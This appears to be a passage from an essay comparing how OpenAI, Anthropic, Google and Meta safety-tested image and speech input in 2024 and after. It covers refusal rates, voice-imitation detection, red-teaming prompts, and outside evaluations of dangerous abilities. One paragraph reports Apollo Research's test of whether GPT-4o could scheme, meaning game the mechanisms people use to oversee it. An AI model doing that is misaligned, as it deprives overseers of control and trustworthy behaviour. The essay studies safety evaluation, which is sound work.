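OpenAI repeated the PDF's scores in an October copy of the card. The PDF and the web page both support the card's main conclusion, that refusals carried over well from text to speech, but 7% of the spoken answers were unsafe in the PDF and practically none were on the web page. The tables also don't give the number of prompts. If there were a few hundred, the two-point gap between text and speech in the PDF could easily be due to chance.

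The tests used clean recordings of a synthetic voice. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour became less reliable with poor sound quality, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, but it gives no rates. People use a voice mode in kitchens and on trains, so the 93% applies to better conditions than many users had. OpenAI also compared safety behaviour across its range of accents and found no differences, but those voices were synthetic too.

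Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI ran its existing text filter over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked some harmful content. Like the old voice mode, the filter works only from transcribed text, so it misses a menacing tone.

### Risks that exist only in speech

Some of the risks OpenAI tested for have no equivalent in text. A model that accepts audio might identify people by their voices, which could expose private people to surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the words themselves give the answer. If an unknown person says "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should still name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the quotation.

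| Behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when the words identify the person | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

The first row shows the most reassuring result. The early model failed about one time in six, and the released model failed one time in 50. The released model also answered more of the legitimate questions, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more often.

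The last row combines two rules. GPT-4o should refuse to guess things that a voice cannot reveal, such as how intelligent the speaker is. It should answer cautiously when the voice gives some evidence, such as an accent. The released model still got 16% of these cases wrong, and the combined score doesn't show whether it guessed too freely or refused too often.

OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice, a fault that a text-only model can't have. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the red-teamer's. OpenAI responded with a detector that compares the output with the approved voice while the model is speaking, and ends the conversation if they don't match.

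In OpenAI's tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That percentage would probably be lower in everyday use. OpenAI put many deviating clips into the test, but real deviations are rare, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the detector may cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

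These tests are the strongest part of the card. OpenAI based them on what a voice can reveal or imitate and measured how often the model made mistakes. It covered images much more briefly, reporting in a footnote that it found no risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4 with vision.

### METR and Apollo Research

Two outside organisations also looked for dangerous abilities in GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released it with text output. METR gave a simple agent based on GPT-4o long computer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people given different amounts of time. METR and the web version of the card give the number of tasks as 77, while the PDF gives 86. According to the PDF, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

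Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4o could scheme, which it defines as gaming the mechanisms people use to oversee an AI. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what others believe, but poor at using that ability to complete a task. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

In a discussion of the card on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) called these outside tests "better than nothing" but wrote that tests before release would have been much better. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its GPT-4o report to 7 August, 86 days after the launch. If METR had found something alarming, hundreds of millions of people could already have been using the model. OpenAI could still have delayed the wider release of the voice mode, but it described the outside tests as mostly concerning text and vision, so they gave it little information about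 whether speech was safe.

Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic gave a nearly final version to the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, for testing. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

### How did other vendors test images?

Anthropic published the clearest figures on images. Its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes 378 red-teaming prompts that combined pictures and text, on topics such as fraud, weapons and violent extremism. Claude 3 Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of them (97.9%) and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet to 375 (99.2%). A difference of five prompts does not prove that the smaller model was safer.

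Anthropic scored each response a second time for whether the model described the picture accurately and gave a useful answer. A model can pass the first test by misreading the picture, for example by mistaking a photograph of a weapon for one of a kitchen tool and giving a harmless reply about cooking. Anthropic found that the models sometimes described things that were not in the picture and sometimes failed to notice that a picture was harmful, especially when the text beside it was innocent. Better vision could change both results but might not improve them, because a model that recognises the weapon can also answer questions about it.

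Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months later, had much better vision than Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic's addendum to the model card reported no new safety results for images. Its refusal tests used two sets of written prompts. Anthropic did repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, although its own policy did not require this for such a small improvement over Opus.

Google tested its models on images and video but described the results in words rather than numbers. For images, experienced content moderators chose the pictures and wrote questions intended to provoke harmful answers. *Gemini* reports that the later models did notably better than the first ones. For video, Google drew on a group of more than 1,000 employees representing 39 countries and regions. The models needed the most improvement on hateful and dangerous content, partly because they made claims that nothing in the video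 supported.

Google also asked its models questions that a picture of a person usually can't answer, such as the person's level of education. The models could be led to guess, but Google didn't find that their guesses were consistently worse for any one group. OpenAI tested for the same fault with voices and, unlike Google, published a rate. The phrase "notable improvements" could mean that harmful answers fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, so outsiders can't compare the result with Anthropic's figures.

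Meta also described its image tests in general terms. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company analysed safety for each of Llama 3's capabilities, including the multimodal ones. According to Meta's *Responsible AI*, the company extended earlier tests, on subjects from violent crime to chemical and biological weapons, to the risks of image input for Llama 3.2.

Because Llama 3.2 has open weights, Meta also offers developers a separate filter. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a model that checks images and text together for 13 kinds of hazard. Earlier versions checked only text. Unlike OpenAI's speech filter, which works on transcripts, this model receives the image itself. The score in the paper comes from Meta's internal test. The filter protects only users whose developer has installed it.

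In Meta's research on speech, the safety result depended on the choice of measure. *Spirit LM* (2024) compares a cascade of separate models with an experimental model that takes in and produces speech. The two were about equal on one measure of toxic language, but on another the speech model added more toxicity, especially when both input and output were speech. The paper suggests that the model's speech training data may have contained more toxic material.

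### Do dangerous abilities appear in text first?

The main defence of the 2024 tests is that language models are strongest in text. GPT-4o, for example, did much better on written logic puzzles than on spoken ones. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in text is unlikely to manage one in speech, so a low risk rating in text covers speech too. Hacking is also done largely at a command line, where pictures add little. Testers with limited time do best to focus on the tests most likely to reveal dangerous capabilities.

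The argument works for abilities but not for refusals, because a model can have the same knowledge in every modality and still refuse less reliably to share it in one of them. Google found that safety training on text did little against requests that combined text with an image. *SafeBench* (2024) compared six groups of open multimodal models with the language models they were built on and reports a similar problem. Most of the language models were safe on their own, but training them to process images tended to weaken their safeguards. Multimodal models built on three language models with similar safety scores had very different scores from one another. Testers therefore can't use a model's text score to determine how safe it will be once it accepts images.

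Even for abilities, the argument fails where the important information is in a picture. Laboratory work is the obvious case. Suppose a beginner has a yeast culture that won't grow properly and wants to know why. Someone has to recognise the fault from its appearance, and someone has to know the remedy. Say the beginner can describe the fault correctly 30% of the time, a model can recognise it in a photograph 70% of the time, and the model knows the remedy for 80% of the faults:

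| Situation | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner describes the culture to a text-only model | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |
| Beginner sends a photograph to a multimodal model | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Written test with an expert's description | 1 × 0.8 | 80% |

Image input more than doubles what the beginner can achieve, but both models score 80% on the written test. The test doesn't measure how much more useful the model's knowledge becomes to someone who can't describe what is wrong, though it doesn't underestimate the knowledge itself. Biosecurity experts worry about such people because someone with expertise needs less help.

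In 2024, GPT-4o's vision was probably too poor for this to matter much. Scientists among OpenAI's red-teamers found that it could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth or identify a protein family from an image, but it often misread technical terms and figures with several panels. OpenAI called this ability unreliable. The VIALS results showed that by 2026, models that could enlarge and measure images had become much more useful for this kind of picture.

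Evaluators have since added pictures to some of their biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers practical problems in the laboratory, and many of its questions include images. The best models outscored most of the expert virologists who took it. Running the test without the images would show how much they contributed to the models' scores. If the scores hardly changed, a text test would have been enough to reveal the risk, but if they fell sharply, a developer who tested only text would have underestimated it.

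### What has changed since 2024?

METR's evaluation of GPT-4o came almost three months after the model's release, but outside testers now often get access earlier. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar evaluation of GPT-5, in which OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions so that METR could judge whether its measurements were misleading.

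Testers who get earlier access don't necessarily cover more modalities. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their results as a partial assessment, limited to specific domains. These institutes and the developers organise their tests by threat, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. That makes sense, because a weapon does the same damage whether its maker typed or spoke to the model. But each test then includes images or speech only if its designers decide that they matter for that threat.

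Developers' current rules have the same structure. Google's content policies for Gemini 2.5 apply to every kind of input, so the model should not give suicide instructions in reply to either a photograph or a sentence. Only tests in each modality can show whether the model meets that standard. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, based on its assessment of what Sonnet 5.5 can do. If the tests behind such a decision left out pictures, a developer could put a model with unusually good vision in too low a category.

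The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the modalities of their models' inputs and outputs. Modalities are also among the criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so need closer evaluation. The code of practice that accompanies the law includes a form for this documentation. A regulator can learn from the completed form that a model accepts audio, but still needs test results to know how the model responds to it.

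Models seem to have become better at using images to recognise danger. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests models in longer conversations where the user's intention changes gradually and some of the warning signs are in an image. The stronger models it tested responded more cautiously when given the image than when given only text. *SafeBench* found the opposite, but the two benchmarks use different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the old weakness has gone.
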